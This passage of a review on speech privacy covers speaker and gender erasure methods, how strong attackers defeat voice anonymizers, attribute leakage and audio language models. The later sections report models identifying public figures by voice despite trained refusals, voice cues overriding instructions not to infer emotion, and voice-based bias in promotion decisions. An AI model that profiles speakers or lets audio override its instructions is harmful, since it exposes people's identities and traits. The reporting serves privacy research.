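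For privacy, the nonlinear traces of speaker information that survive removal matter more than the word error rate. The output layer that turns HuBERT's last vectors into letters cannot use these traces because it is linear, but an attacker's nonlinear classifier can.

### Why identity is harder to erase than gender

An eraser will usually have been trained on many people of a new customer's gender, but never on the customer herself. Naowarat and colleagues measured how much this matters in layer 11 of the base version of HuBERT, where each vector has 768 numbers. They trained a linear probe to recognise 40 speakers from single frames and tested it on other frames from the same people. Before erasure, the probe was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing.

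When the researchers fitted LEACE to the frames that also trained the probe, accuracy on the test frames fell to 2.7%, so the erasure was complete as measured by a linear probe. When they fitted it to 40 other speakers, accuracy fell only to 54.4%. This is partly because LEACE removes only the directions in which the average vectors of the speakers it was fitted to differ, and 40 averages can differ in at most about 40 directions. Other people's voices also differ in directions in which those 40 averages do not.

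An obvious remedy is to fit the erasure method to more speakers. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers and varied how many of the most important directions they removed. They also trained a probe to recognise speech sounds to check whether the erasure damaged information about the words.

| Directions removed, out of 768 | New speakers recognised | Errors in recognising speech sounds |
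|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing the first hundred directions cuts speaker recognition by more than two thirds and barely affects the speech sounds. After that, each further reduction in recognition does more damage to the speech sounds. With 500 directions removed, almost two thirds of the vector, the probe still recognises speakers two and a half times as often as guessing would, and errors on speech sounds have risen by 40%. These results come from a linear probe on single frames, so an attacker with whole recordings would probably do better.

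Choosing another layer does not avoid the problem. Using the smaller set of 40 speakers, Naowarat and colleagues found no layer of HuBERT in which LEACE could isolate the identity of new speakers. Leakage was highest in the early layers.

A different linear method avoids the need for a fixed list of speakers. Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, fit a linear regression that predicts each of WavLM's vectors from the speaker embedding of the same recording, and subtract the prediction:

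η = s − (Aᵀd + b)

Here s is WavLM's vector for one frame, and d is the speaker embedding, shortened to 128 numbers. A and b are the regression's slope matrix and intercept, and η is the part of s that the regression does not predict. For each new speaker, the software computes a new d and subtracts the resulting prediction from s.

Ruggiero and colleagues fitted the regression to nearly 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on ten speakers from the collection's test set. A classifier recognised them 82.3% of the time from the original vectors and 55.7% from the corrected ones. Guessing among ten people would be right about 10% of the time, so the corrected vectors still contain speaker information, although the researchers call them speaker-independent. They mainly wanted to improve voice conversion, for which removing part of the speaker information can be enough, and they report that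 their vectors improved it. The method has another drawback for privacy, because the software must compute a voiceprint of each speaker to hide the voice, and that voiceprint could be stolen unless the software deletes it at once.

### Using an explanation to choose what to disturb

LEACE and the regression change every recording using a formula fitted in advance. In *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, Li, Zhu and Li (2025) first look for the numbers in a vector that reveal the speaker, then disturb those numbers most. This is the most direct attempt to use the results of inspecting a model to remove speaker information.

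They averaged a speech model's vectors over each recording, attached a separate speaker embedding of 192 numbers and trained a classifier to recognise 40 English speakers from the two together. They then used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a classifier's decision among its inputs. Their measure of remaining speaker information is the share of the credit that goes to the speech model:

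residual = credit to the speech model's numbers / credit to all numbers

Both sums ignore the sign of the credit, so evidence for and against a speaker counts equally. In the large version of HuBERT, the residual was 18.8% at layer 21 and 11.0% at layer 18. Transcription was about equally accurate from either layer, with word error rates of 2.11% and 2.09%. By this measure, a developer could remove some speaker information without making transcription less accurate, just by taking the vectors from layer 18 instead of layer 21.

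To remove more speaker information, Li and colleagues added random noise to the vectors from layer 21, with the most noise going to the numbers whose credit was furthest from the average. At a medium setting, the residual fell to 2.2% and the word error rate rose from 2.11% to 2.16%. At the strongest setting, the residual was 0.00% and the word error rate was 2.30%. These losses are much smaller than those Krishnan and colleagues found when they erased gender from HuBERT.

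However, the speaker may still be recognisable from the filtered vectors even when the residual is zero. The classifier always had a separate speaker embedding as well, and if it learned to identify everyone from that, the residual would be zero however much the speech model's vectors revealed. Li and colleagues do not report the decisive test, which is to train a new classifier on the filtered vectors alone. In their own comparison, ContentVec, a model trained to carry less speaker information, has a residual of only 5.5%, yet they cite an earlier test in which speakers were correctly identified from its vectors 37.7% of the time.

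A second filter's results are also hard to explain if the residual measures speaker information. This filter shrinks the ten numbers, out of 1,024, with the most credit. As described, shrinking them by 1% reduced the residual from 18.8% to 4.7%, while shrinking them by 42% reduced it only to 10.1%. Li and colleagues may have labelled the settings in an unexpected way. If not, the smaller change removed more speaker information than the larger one, which would suggest that the measure is unstable.

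Until someone tests the filtered vectors on new speakers, developers have no good reason to prefer this method for protecting privacy. The attributions came from a classifier that learned 40 particular voices, and Naowarat and colleagues' results suggest that other voices may depend on other parts of the vector. The idea behind the method is still attractive because it leaves alone the numbers that seem to matter only for the words.

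### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can read

Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways, so a stronger eraser has to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for each group. In the two-number example, it would also have to make the women's vectors spread as widely as the men's. Researchers have mostly developed such methods on text.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, first applied LEACE and then kept only a smaller set of directions, chosen to make the vectors of women and men as hard to tell apart as possible. On the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used, a small neural network could at first read gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy. When they kept 150 directions, the network's accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% for guessing. But accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%,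 and with only 50 directions it fell to 54.1%. LEACE alone had lowered accuracy by two points on much the same task. Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found the same kind of trade-off with another method. The trade-off was milder in more capable language models, whose vectors keep different properties further apart.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a conditional guarantee against every kind of classifier. The method trains one network to compress each vector into a code and a second to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender. Training also penalizes any statistical link between the code and gender. Because the second network is given the gender, the code can leave it out but must keep everything else. If the rebuilding is perfect and the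 code is fully independent of gender, then the code reveals nothing about gender and keeps all the other information.

Simai and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition exactly. Their proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did little harm, but speech may depart from it further. Pitch, for example, differs between men and women and also conveys emotion. None of these three studies tested speech models, so it is unknown how much their methods would reduce transcription accuracy.

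Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to protect an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which neither the eraser nor any test would detect.

### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

Removing an attribute from a collection as a whole can leave it readable within parts of the collection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is unavoidable in some cases. The paper tested the result on face photographs and chest X-rays, not speech, but the proof applies to any vectors.

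Suppose a clinic wants to share speech vectors so that other hospitals can detect a disease, without revealing the patients' gender. In its collection, 70% of the men and 30% of the women are ill. A linear detector gives every ill patient a score of 10 and every healthy one a score of 0. The men therefore average 7 and the women 3, which is enough for LEACE to treat the score as information about gender. To make the averages equal, the erasure could lower every man's score by 2 and raise every woman's by 2:

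| | Ill | Healthy | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| Women | 12 | 2 | 5 |

The averages now match, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can tell their gender from the score, which was impossible before. The detector is also worse at telling ill men from healthy women, whose scores are now 6 points apart instead of 10. More generally, when an attribute is associated with the task, a linear eraser that makes the overall averages equal must either destroy the linear information needed for the task or leave some of the attribute readable among people with the same task label. The same is true of perfect nonlinear erasure.

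The X-ray experiment used 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Attacks were scored by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, a linear probe on the data used for fitting scored exactly 0.5, so the vectors would have passed a routine check before release. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis and trained a classifier on other patients could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUC for this attack was 0.77, down from 0.87 before erasure. The AUC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

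He, Li and colleagues also tried a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear detector recovered to 0.87, but the attacker's AUC stayed at 0.77, so the vectors became more useful without becoming more private. Most of the leaked information was nonlinear, as it was in the face photographs, where LEACE left attackers with more than nine tenths of their advantage over guessing.

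Associations of this kind are common in speech. For example, dementia is more frequent in old age, so a clinic that erased age from its vectors could make dementia harder to detect and still leave patients' ages partly readable among those with the same diagnosis. It is not yet known whether speech models leak as much as the image models did, but a developer could find out with the same test.

### What removal achieves for gender and for identity

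Gender is close to the best case for linear erasure. Datasets label it with only two values, so LEACE has to remove just one direction per layer, and thousands of speakers are available for each value. Erasure also works fairly well on new people, at least in text. After Naowarat and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors, a linear probe's accuracy on new biographies fell from 99.1% to 58.6%, when guessing would score 53.5%. In versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, accuracy fell only to 68.5%, so a developer should fit and test the eraser on the exact model that will ship.

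Erasing gender can therefore stop a linear component from relying on it, such as a layer that scores job interviews from the encoder's vectors. Erasure protects stored vectors much less, because a thief can use a nonlinear classifier to recover gender. The methods that resist such classifiers have so far reduced accuracy considerably on text.

How well identity can be removed depends on whether the developer knows in advance whose voices need protection. A research group that shares vectors from 40 volunteers can fit LEACE to those volunteers and prevent a linear probe from telling them apart. The group would have to refit it whenever someone joined, and test the vectors against stronger classifiers before releasing them. Developers of a voice assistant have no such list, because new people use it every day. They can make strangers harder to recognise by removing about a hundred directions,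 but they should still treat the resulting vectors as personal data that could identify someone.

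## What an attacker can still learn from protected speech

Step 4 of the argument requires protection to hold against someone who is trying to undo it. The same protection can work against one attacker and fail against another, so we can't say how much the protected speech exposes without specifying the attacker. For example, erasing speaker identity from a model's vectors hid the 40 people whose recordings researchers used to fit the eraser, but a probe still recognised other people more than half the time.

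Attackers differ in how much audio they have, what they know about the disguise, and what they want to learn. Some have one disguised recording, some have hundreds, and some have no audio at all. Some know which software disguised the voice and have a copy of it. Some want to identify the speaker, while others only want to know whether two recordings come from the same person, or whether the speaker has a foreign accent.

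### How anonymized speech is scored

Researchers usually test anonymized speech with the methods of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020. Contestants build software that anonymizes recordings and, since 2024, must also preserve the speaker's emotion. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe the test as a game between a user and an attacker:

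1. The user runs each recording through the anonymizer before sharing it.
2. The attacker has named recordings of the people of interest and a copy of the anonymizer. Running the named recordings through it makes them comparable with the user's.
3. A speaker recogniser trained on other anonymized speech gives each pair of disguised recording and known person a similarity score.
4. The attacker declares a match whenever the score is above a threshold.

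A low threshold produces many false matches, and a high one misses many true ones. The equal error rate (EER) comes from the threshold at which both errors are equally frequent:

EER = false matches / different-speaker pairs = missed matches / same-speaker pairs

A higher error rate means better protection, and an attacker who guessed at random would have a rate of 50%. In the 2024 challenge, the rate was 4.6% for unprotected speech and 34% for speech protected by B5, an anonymizer that the organizers supplied as a baseline. B5 converts the speech sounds in a recording into a compressed code, then uses that code and the original pitch to generate speech in another voice. The test had 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so at 34% the attacker would miss about 340 true matches and declare about 7,000 false ones.

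The highest score among the 36 entries was 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. That system hid the voice by transcribing each recording and having a speech generator read out the text, which discarded nearly everything except the words. The word error rate rose only from 1.85% to 3.75%, but a classifier's average recall across four emotions fell from 71% to 31%, when guessing would give 25%.

The score also depends heavily on what the attacker has trained on. *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents an anonymizer for live speech, distinguishes *lazy-informed* attackers, who train on ordinary speech, from *semi-informed* ones, who train on anonymized speech. Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Features*, tested their anonymizer against both. On the same recordings, the equal error rate was 21.2% for the lazy-informed attacker and 11.4% for the semi-informed one. They also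 added an adversarial speaker classifier during training. In the most intelligible of these versions, the semi-informed rate rose only to 13.7%, while the word error rate rose from 2.6% to 62.5%.

### Scores fall as attackers improve

The 2024 challenge tested every anonymizer against the same type of recognizer with the same settings. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to build better attacks on seven of the anonymizers, including B5. The best attacks lowered the equal error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25 to 44%. The organizers concluded that the 2024 challenge had overestimated the protection, although the best anonymizers still kept the rate above 25%. The system that had scored 49.5% was not among the seven, so it has not been tested in the same way.

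The latest edition, in 2026, adopts a stronger standard attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, says the attacker's recognizer is trained on about 9,000 hours of speech that software has converted from one voice to another, and then on the output of the anonymizer under test. B5 scored 21.3% against this attacker. Schneider and colleagues report that B5's score fell to 17.1% after the organizers fixed a bug in the scoring software and updated the list of pairs, compared with 3.4% for unprotected speech. An older method, which only shifts the resonances of the voice, scored 3.7% and so gave almost no protection.

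The stronger attacker may not account for the whole drop from 34% to 17.1%, because the new test also pairs men with women, who may be easier to tell apart even after anonymization. Still, a hospital that published recordings in 2024 because B5 scored 34% would now have reason to worry, and it could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

Two baselines in the 2026 challenge's multilingual track show how much rhythm and melody reveal about who is speaking. Both transcribe the speech and generate it again in an artificial voice. One copies the original pitch, loudness and timing, with some random changes, while the other leaves them to the speech generator. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the equal error rate, which is higher when protection is better, was 11.8% for the system that copies them and 40.5% for the one that does not. The second system's rate ranged from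 22.7% in English to 47.3% in German, so testing it only in German would greatly overestimate how well it protects English speakers.

### A few confident matches

An equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the share of strangers wrongly matched equals the share of true matches missed, and few real attackers would choose that threshold. Suppose an attacker searches for one person among 10,000 disguised recordings of strangers. With an equal error rate of 35%, about 3,500 strangers would match, and the search would be almost useless. A careful attacker would raise the threshold until only about one stranger matched, and accept that the search would often miss the right person.

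*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such an attacker succeeds against B5. It tested an ordinary speaker recogniser and one trained further on anonymized speech. The second recogniser compared each anonymized recording with either the average of a known person's recordings or the most similar of those recordings. The table shows the results for real speech, using 30 or 200 recordings of each known person. "Found" is the share of true matches that the attacker detects while falsely matching one stranger in 10,000.

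| Attacker | EER, 30 recordings | Found, 30 recordings | EER, 200 recordings | Found, 200 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, average | 47.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained recogniser, average | 36.3% | 0.2% | 36.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained recogniser, most similar recording | 35.1% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 52.8% |

With 30 recordings, the two trained attackers have almost the same equal error rate, but one finds 18.8% of people and the other 0.2%. An auditor who used the ordinary recogniser would have reported that B5 gave nearly perfect protection. The percentages are rough, because allowing one false match in 10,000 means only about five false matches among the 50,000 different-speaker pairs tested, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

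This attack is much less dangerous for someone with a few minutes of public speech than for a podcaster or politician with hundreds of recordings online. Protection can also differ between groups. One anonymizer in the 2024 challenge had an equal error rate of 34% for women and 20% for men, a difference that a single average would hide.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried to infer gender and accent from the anonymized speech. Directly comparing vectors from two recordings worked about as well as guessing, but a simple classifier trained on pairs of recordings separated the groups almost perfectly. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the replacement voices by gender and accent, so the classifier may have detected traits of the replacement voice instead of traces of the original speaker.

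### How four weak attributes single out one person

An attacker can sometimes identify a speaker without matching voices. Suppose a hospital with 240 employees runs an anonymous complaints line and disguises the callers' voices. A manager infers from one message that the caller is a woman over fifty who has a Scottish accent and works as a nurse. Half of the staff are women, a quarter are over fifty, one in ten has a Scottish accent and a third are nurses. If these traits are independent, the number of candidates falls from 240 to 120, then to 30, 3 and 1. Each trait alone would leave at least 24 candidates, but together they provide 7.9 bits of information, the amount needed to single out one person among 240.

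The people in a group who share a profile form an *anonymity set*, whose size is written as k. A person with k = 1 is unique. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) measured k for 72 celebrities in a collection of YouTube recordings. Each profile consisted of gender, one of three age groups, one of 29 accents (approximated by nationality) and one of six types of profession. By their true attributes, 38.9% of the celebrities were unique. The researchers then used classifiers to infer the attributes from many recordings of each person. The classifiers were right about gender 99% of the time but about profession only 60%, and 31.9% of the celebrities were unique by their inferred attributes.

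These errors did not protect people consistently. They made fewer people unique but also broke up some larger groups. The share of people in anonymity sets of fewer than ten people rose from 72.2% to 80.6%.

However, being unique among 72 people is weak evidence of being unique in a city. The four attributes allow only 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 profiles, so at most 1,044 people could be unique even among a million. The manager can identify the nurse because he already knows she works at the hospital.

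A unique profile that is wrong also does little to identify someone, unless the classifier repeats the mistake on other recordings of that person. Suppose it wrongly labels the nurse's accent Irish. A manager who searches the staff records for an Irish nurse will not find her, but one who has run the same classifier on everyone's voicemail greetings may find her, because it may have labeled her accent Irish there too.

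Rahman and colleagues tested both kinds of search. The attacker had one recording of each of the 72 people, disguised or not, and tried to match the profile inferred from each recording to a list of the same people. The list contained either their true attributes or attributes inferred from their unprotected speech. If several people on the list matched, the attacker picked one at random. The attacker had no copy of the anonymizer, and the classifiers had been trained only on ordinary speech. The table gives the share of people the attacker failed to name.

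| Recording | Errors with true attributes | Errors with inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72% | 67% |
| McAdams, which shifts the resonances | 76% | 78% |
| STTTS, which transcribes the speech sounds and generates them in an artificial voice | 62% | 82% |
| NAC, which uses a neural codec to generate another voice | 70% | 71% |
| ASRBN, the anonymizer also called B5 | 58% | 82% |

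If everyone had the same profile, the attacker would name the right person 1.4% of the time. When the list contained inferred attributes, the attacker named 33% of people from unprotected speech and still named 18 to 29% after anonymization. The codec-based system hardly helped, lowering the attacker's success rate by only four percentage points compared with unprotected speech.

Two of the figures for true attributes look impossible. An attacker who uses a list of true attributes can name someone only if all four inferred attributes are right. After anonymization with STTTS, the classifier was right about profession for 26% of people, so the attacker could have named at most 26%, but the error rate of 62% implies 38%. The figure for ASRBN has the same problem. This could have happened if the researchers left out people who matched nobody on the list, in which case the other column may also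 overstate the attacker's success. The experiment makes it plausible that attributes help identify people after anonymization, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

An attacker who already knows the speaker's name may still want to learn the speaker's attributes, which an audio language model might guess during an ordinary conversation. The equal error rate does not measure this risk.

### What model updates reveal

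Some companies try to avoid the problem by never collecting recordings. In *federated learning*, each user's phone trains its own copy of a model on the user's speech and sends only the changed weights to a server. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tested what the server's operator could infer by comparing the weights before and after training on a single recording. The attacker never received audio or transcripts from the targeted speakers. The table gives the accuracy of some of these inferences. Each is a choice between two options, so guessing would be right about half the time.

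| Attribute | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age, 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria, a disorder of articulation | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |

Gender was the hardest attribute to recover here, although it is usually the easiest for probes to read from a model's vectors. A developer who relied on probe scores to decide what to protect in a federated system would start with gender and might overlook accent.

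Al-Ali and colleagues think that traits rare in a model's earlier training data are the most exposed, because unfamiliar speech changes the weights in more distinctive ways. To test this, they first ran the attack on wav2vec 2.0, where it identified each of ten accents with at least 90% accuracy. After they trained the shared model on 137 recordings covering those ten accents, the attack's accuracy fell to at most 20% for each. The attack still worked well on five accents that the extra training had not covered, including Japanese and Polish, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 1.00.

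This is good evidence about accents in wav2vec 2.0, which learned from audiobooks read by native speakers. The explanation fits other results less well. Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual speech, yet its updates revealed accent more clearly than HuBERT's. Both age groups are presumably common among people who read audiobooks. The tests were also small, with only 70 men in the age experiment. The attack was simple, and a stronger one might detect even the accents that the extra training covered.

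If the finding holds, training on more varied accents can improve both accuracy and privacy, unlike most of the design choices discussed earlier. It is already a standard way to improve transcripts for people with those accents, and here it also reduced what their updates revealed. People whose accents are left out of the training data would have less accurate transcripts and more exposed updates.

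### Which attackers to test against

A failed attack, like a failed probe, shows only that this attacker could not find the information, so neither proves that a system is safe. Developers who publish a score should say which attacker they tested against, and anyone who relies on the score should check whether someone has since built a stronger attacker.

However, researchers discovered that B5 protects speakers less than its first score suggested only because they kept inspecting it. Its code is public, other teams could attack it, and the organizers then made the standard attacker stronger. If B5 had been a closed product, its customers might still be relying on the 34% score, and a capable attacker who found the weakness would have had no reason to report it.

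Developers cannot test against every attacker, so someone has to decide which ones to test against. *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* (Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson, 2026) calls on researchers to define realistic threat models in consultation with stakeholders and in line with the law. Each threat model would specify what the attacker can do and how they intend to use the inferred attributes. The paper also recommends testing whether the profile inferred for a speaker is the same in every recording, since a consistent profile can be used to track someone even if it is wrong.

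Consulting speakers could change which test a developer runs. The hospital's staff would probably worry most about a manager who has the staff list and everyone's voicemail greetings. Volunteers whose recordings a university publishes might worry more about a stranger who has no list but can find hundreds of their videos online. Neither group could judge its risk from an equal error rate based on a handful of recordings per person.

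## Systems that need the voice: audio language models and voice cloning

Removing or disguising speaker information works only where a system can do without it. A pronunciation tutor has to analyze how the learner speaks, and a speech generator for someone who has lost their speech has to reproduce that person's voice. Developers of these systems can instead limit where the voice data goes and what the system does with it.

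### What reaches the language model

Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant whether she can take two more painkillers. She has a Scottish accent, her speech is slurred, and a child is talking behind her. A cascaded pipeline handles the request in four steps:

1. A transcription model turns the recording into vectors, and the vectors into text.
2. The pipeline passes the text to a language model.
3. The language model writes a reply.
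4. A speech generator reads the reply aloud.

A direct system has no transcript in the middle. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe its three main parts as an encoder, a projector and a language model. They work as follows:

1. The encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors.
2. The projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text.
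3. The software joins the converted vectors to those for any written instructions.
4. The language model predicts its reply, piece by piece, from the whole sequence.

| Information about the request | Cascaded pipeline | Direct system |
|---|---|---|
| Words and grammar | Reach the language model | Reach the language model |
| Accent | Mostly lost, apart from dialect words | Reaches it |
| Slurring or emotion | Mostly lost | Reaches it |
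| Pitch and timbre | Lost | Reach it, unless the encoder or projector discards them |
| The child in the background | Lost, unless the transcript includes the child's words | Reaches it |

The pipeline protects the woman's voice only if its operator also deletes the recording and the transcription model's vectors. Even then, her words may reveal something about her. If she asks "Will I take two more for this wee headache?", the transcript suggests she is from Scotland. Some transcripts identify the speaker. When He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could recognise public figures by voice, they first discarded the clips in which it could name the speaker from the transcript alone.

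### Naming and judging people by their voices

He and colleagues tested models that their makers have since superseded, but the experiments still clearly show what direct access to a voice can allow. The researchers collected up to 150 clips of each of 12 public figures, all from videos released after GPT-4o's training data ended. When GPT-4o gave a name, it was right for every clip of Donald Trump but for only 11.5% of those of the poet Ocean Vuong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right for between 4.1% and 54.4% of clips, depending on the speaker. The open model Qwen2-Audio never recognised eight of the 12. It had no effective safeguard, so He and colleagues attributed this to its weaker general performance.

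All 12 people have many named recordings online, and a model is unlikely to be able to name someone if its training never linked her voice to her name. Software that matches two recordings of the same person is a greater risk to private people, but this experiment did not measure that kind of matching.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, says that it refused to identify a voice in 98% of the tests where it should have, up from 83% for an early version. In He and colleagues' tests, however, it refused only between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time.

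The same researchers tested whether a voice could affect a decision when nobody had asked about the speaker. They used 43 synthetic voices, each saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked the models whether to promote the employee. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%). For a makeup salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%. Gemini showed little difference for the construction worker, and Qwen2-Audio favoured the female voices. He and colleagues also note that some variants of the scenario showed little or no bias. With so few voices and such uneven results, the experiment is poor evidence that audio models generally favour men, but it strongly suggests that a voice can change a decision. This could not have happened in a cascaded pipeline, because every voice would have produced the same transcript.

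*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of newer models, supports the same conclusion. It presented pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and asked which one was more suitable. The fair response was to decline to choose. On questions about competence, Gemini-3-Pro stayed neutral 69% of the time when written English descriptions stated a difference such as gender, but only 4% of the time when both candidates spoke the same script and only their voices or background sounds differed. A model that always picks the first speaker would also score badly on this measure without favouring any group, so the researchers played the voices in both orders. In one example, Qwen3-Omni chose the man as chief architect both times.

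### What models guess about strangers

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio language models would infer personal traits from a voice. They played 22,064 clips to 13 models, asked about eight attributes and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows results for the nine models they list as open, the highest score from any model, and the refusals of GPT-4o-Audio, which refused most often on several attributes.

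| Attribute | Mean accuracy, open models | Mean refusals, open models | Best accuracy, all models | Refusals, GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 0.6% | 96.4% | 63.4% |
| Age | 30.5% | 0.8% | 50.3% | 25.9% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 0.1% | 54.1% | 54.4% |
| Education | 14.5% | 5.3% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Income | 25.9% | 20.1% | 61.2% | 94.2% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 49.3% |
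| Health | 42.9% | 10.2% | 49.6% | 20.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 11.5% | 43.8% | 100.0% |

The open models identified speakers' gender with a mean accuracy of 92.89% and almost never refused to answer. On education, only Qwen3-Omni-Flash did better than the 25% expected from random guessing, assuming the four levels in the published examples are the only ones. Some scores are low because refusals count as wrong answers, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't identify the trait. Other evasions may count as wrong too. GPT-4o-Audio was right about gender in only 12% of the cases it did not refuse, which is hard to explain if it was really choosing between two answers.

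High scores can also overstate how much a model infers from the voice. Wang, Lin and colleagues gave the models the same questions without sound to find their default answers. Adding a voice hardly changed MERaLION's answers, especially for social attributes such as income, yet the model had the second-highest income score, at 52%. If a model can be right half the time while making little use of the recording, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61% is less alarming than it looks.

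The labels for social attributes come mainly from the official biographies of people who gave public lectures. Human reviewers kept only facts stated explicitly in the sources, so the labels are probably accurate, but lecture recordings contain cues besides the speaker's voice. When one model predicted that a speaker had a doctorate, its explanation mentioned the "formal, academic setting". Wang, Lin and colleagues tried to rule out help from the words by giving models only transcripts. The best scores were worse than guessing, but this control cannot rule out help from the sound of a lecture hall.

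The health labels are even less useful, because they belong to 1,452 recordings of coughs, laughter, sighs and similar sounds. They cannot show whether a model detects illness in ordinary speech.

Making models reason step by step had mixed effects. Qwen3-Omni-Flash gained 22.1 percentage points on accent, 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education, while Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 on income and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 on weight. The main results may already include this reasoning, because Qwen2.5-Omni scores only 19.1% on weight there and could not have lost 23.5 points from that score. If they do, the accent score of Qwen3-Omni-Flash rose from about 6% to 28%, which matches the 4.5-fold increase that Wang, Lin and colleagues report. Reasoning may make some capable models better at profiling, but the evidence comes mostly from one of them.

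### What OpenAI reports about its voice models

According to the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model should refuse questions about a speaker when the sound cannot support an answer, as with intelligence or religion. When the sound could support one, as with accent, it should answer cautiously, for example that the person sounds British. OpenAI reports that correct behaviour on these questions rose from 60% to 84% after training. The rule is the same however the answer will be used, so a recruiter who asks about an applicant's accent gets the same cautious reply as a dialect coach.

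In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, as the default voice model for its paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification and the identification of sensitive traits among the risks its testers explored, but its account of the testing gives no figures for either. According to that account, early versions already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, and the developers concentrated on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Outsiders can compare GPT-4o with its own early version, but they cannot tell from this account whether GPT-Live-1 refuses to identify speakers more reliably than GPT-4o did.

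### Why a model cannot tell who is asking

A call-centre supervisor, a speech therapist and a worried daughter might all play the same recording to an audio language model and ask, "Does she sound upset?" Nothing in the audio identifies which of them is asking. Whoever deploys the model can describe the setting in its instructions, but can also omit the description or give a false one.

Even an accurate description may not be enough. He and colleagues played models 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. They set the scenario in a law firm and instructed the models to refuse to infer emotions at work, a practice that EU law largely forbids. GPT-4o refused for 43.1% of the clips, and Gemini and Qwen2-Audio refused for none. When they received only transcripts, GPT-4o and Gemini always refused. He and colleagues conclude that information in the sound can override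 a model's instructions. Part of the difference may simply be that the transcript of a neutral sentence contains no emotion to report, so the model has no answer to withhold when it refuses.

In other cases the voice shows that the usual answer is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave models requests in a child's voice that would be harmless from an adult, such as how to drill a hole in a wall. They reminded every model that the speaker, the delivery or the background might matter. GPT-4o-Audio answered all 400 requests as if an adult had made them. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, mentioned the child and then warned or declined in 49% of cases. When the researchers instead gave three text models the transcript with the note "The speaker is a child", the safest did so in 92.5% of cases.

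The leading models could usually recognise a child's voice when asked directly. They apparently also had the knowledge needed to respond appropriately, but did not apply it when they heard a child. Results vary widely between models. When someone asked about a sensitive matter while other people were audibly nearby, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94% of cases, while GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8%.

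HearSay counts any statement of a speaker's age as a privacy leak, while VoxSafeBench gives credit for protecting a child only if the model says it noticed one. Training a model never to mention age would therefore improve its score on HearSay but make it fail VoxSafeBench. Whether people want a model to infer age depends on the use. A parent may want an assistant to notice a child, but a job applicant has good reason to object if an interviewer's software estimates her age.

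### Three ways to limit what a model does with a voice

Developers can withhold the sound, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit which features of the voice reach the language model.

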